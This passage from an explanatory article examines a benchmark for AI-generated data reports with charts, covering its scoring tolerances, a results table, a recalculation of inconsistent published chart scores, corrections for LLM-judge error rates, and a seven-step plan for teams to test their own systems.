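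Percentages may differ by up to 2 percentage points, which is a generous tolerance. A sentence that gives the North's growth as 4.8 per cent would pass beside a chart showing 6.4. "Total revenue grew by 3.7 per cent" would also pass, although the true rate is 1.8. Direction has to match exactly, so reporting a small fall as a small rise would fail.

One of the test's own examples breaks these rules. The text gives growth as 20 per cent and the chart shows 5 per cent, so the chart should get an NRA of 0 for a contradictory explanation. Instead it gets 0.5 because the text mentions the chart. Evaluators should decide how to score such cases before they start, since when there are only two charts, a dispute like this over one of them changes NRA by 25 points.

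### What the test found

The text, including its consistency with the charts, counts for 60 per cent of the overall score, and the charts count for 40 per cent. The best system, DeepSeek-R1 with a tool for running code, scored 68.9, compared with 92.3 for reports written independently by people.

| System | Grounding in the data | Text–chart consistency | Accuracy of chart data | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
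| DeepSeek-R1 with code | 59.4 | 69.1 | 85.1 | 68.9 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 58.1 | 68.1 | 83.1 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.3 | 67.2 | 82.4 | 66.8 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 55.9 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.1 | 63.1 | 78.8 | 63.6 |
| TableGPT2-7B | 44.7 | 52.3 | 68.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.5, text only | 51.2 | 0.0 | none | 23.5 |

The grounding score averages the share of verified claims with a measure of how well the report covers the expected findings. A score of 59.4 therefore doesn't mean that 40.6 per cent of the numbers were wrong.

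A separate manual review of 200 reports found invented or wrong numbers in 38.5 per cent of them, and charts that didn't match the data in 22 per cent. Given the sample size, the true share of reports with invented or wrong numbers could reasonably be anywhere from 32 to 45 per cent. If we assume each report had 30 numbers, the error rate per number would be about 1.6 per cent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's grounding score was 57.3 when it also made charts and 49.1 when it wrote only text. Lin and Tang suggest that making a chart may force a model to check its data. That is plausible, particularly if the model calculates the values before plotting them. But the score also rises when a report covers more of the expected findings, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

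The judge was GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was also among the systems tested. When it scored text and charts in one request, overall scores were 8 to 12 points higher than when it scored them separately, and agreed less well with human experts (a correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.89). If either the text or the charts were good, the judge may have overlooked problems in the other.

According to the paper, the researchers accessed the models between November 2025 and January 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about the best systems of December 2026. Scores also depend on the kind of data. DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.5 on retail topics and 61.8 on healthcare, a larger gap than separates most of the leading systems.

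### Recalculating the published table

The arithmetic checks that apply to any document also apply to a paper about numerical accuracy. The paper defines the chart score as the average of the scores for data accuracy, expressiveness, appearance and technical correctness. For DeepSeek-R1 these are 85.1, 78.3, 74.2 and 86.5, which average 81.0, but the table gives a chart score of 80.2.

| System | Average of the four chart scores | Chart score in the table |
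|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 with code | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.6 | 79.6 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 78.3 | 77.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.8 | 77.1 |

For all 14 systems that made charts, the printed chart score differs from the average of its parts by more than 0.1, the most that rounding can explain. Thirteen of the printed chart scores are too low, by 0.4 to 1.3 points, and the one for Claude Opus 4.7 is too high. The text scores all match the average of their parts to within rounding, and the overall scores follow from the printed text and chart scores.

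The discrepancy could have arisen because the test excludes charts whose data it can't extract reliably, so the columns might average slightly different sets of charts. In any case, using the recalculated averages would raise DeepSeek-R1's overall score only from 68.9 to 69.2 and break one tie, but otherwise leave the ranking unchanged.

Two other figures are further off. The paper reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score fell from 66.8 to 38.2 when it wrote text without charts. A report without charts gets zero for the chart part, so its overall score should be 60 per cent of its text score. An overall score of 38.2 would require a text score of 63.7, higher than the 59.0 the model got with charts.

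The figure makes sense if 38.2 is the text score. Without charts, grounding fell to 49.1, novelty fell to 29.3 and consistency must be zero. If the structure score stayed at 76.1, the four scores average 38.6, close to 38.2. The overall score would then be about 23, similar to those of the text-only models in the main table.

The paper also gives 46.5 as the overall score for charts without text, but with a text score of zero, even perfect charts could earn only 40. Perhaps the judge gave some credit for titles and captions. Neither discrepancy affects the main ranking, but the two figures aren't reliable evidence of how much charts or text contribute.

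### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Because a model judge makes mistakes, the share of numbers it flags is usually not the true error rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a standard correction. Applied to errors, it becomes

$$e = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

where $m$ is the share of numbers the judge flags, $s$ the share of wrong numbers it catches, $f$ the share of correct numbers it flags by mistake, and $e$ the estimated true error rate. People have to label a sample of numbers, called a *calibration* set, to estimate $s$ and $f$.

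Suppose a judge catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct numbers. If it flags 13 of 200 numbers, or 6.5 per cent, the estimated error rate is (6.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 2 per cent, which is less than a third of the share it flagged.

With so few errors, the estimate is very sensitive to $f$. If the judge actually flags 4 per cent of correct numbers, the error rate is 3.3 per cent, and if it flags 6 per cent, the error rate is 0.7 per cent. Telling these cases apart would take hundreds of hand-checked numbers. It is usually easier to have a person check every flagged number and a sample of the others.

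Comparing two systems is harder still, because a judge may be better at spotting one system's mistakes than the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures this with $s - f$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, correcting both systems' scores with the same calibration set ranked the less accurate system higher, with high statistical confidence. Each system therefore needs its own calibration set.

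### A minimal test plan

A team can evaluate its own system with about 30 reports and a few days' work.

1. **Choose the requests.** Take 30 that resemble real use, including the largest tables, some missing data and at least one value of zero. Keep a fixed copy of the source data. If the team is comparing systems, every system should get the same requests.
2. **Write down the rules first.** For copied figures and simple calculations, round the source value to the precision shown in the text. List the figures each report must contain. Count a claim as wrong if its number, subject, period, unit or direction is wrong.
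3. **Generate the reports as users would.** Save the model's name, the date, the instructions and the programs that drew the charts. Don't discard bad reports or ask for a second attempt unless the finished product will do so too.
4. **Check them with software and a person.** Queries calculate the correct values for the prose, and the plotting software supplies the charts' values. A person then reads every report with the alarms visible, looking especially at comparisons and at claims without digits. A second person checks ten of the reports without seeing the first person's marks, to find out how much the first one missed.
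5. **Keep separate counts.** Record errors in the prose, errors in the charts, disagreements between the two, missing figures and claims that nobody could check. A single combined score would hide which part of the system needs work.
6. **Give both error rates and their uncertainty.** Suppose 9 of 900 numbers are wrong and they fall in 4 of the 30 reports. The rates are 1 per cent of numbers and 13 per cent of reports. Independent errors would have affected about 8 reports, so these probably have shared causes, such as a misread column. Even if no report contains an error, the true share of faulty reports could still be nearly 10 per cent.
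7. **Repeat the test after every change of model or instructions.** Compare the results request by request, and add a few new requests each time so that the team doesn't tune the system to the old ones.
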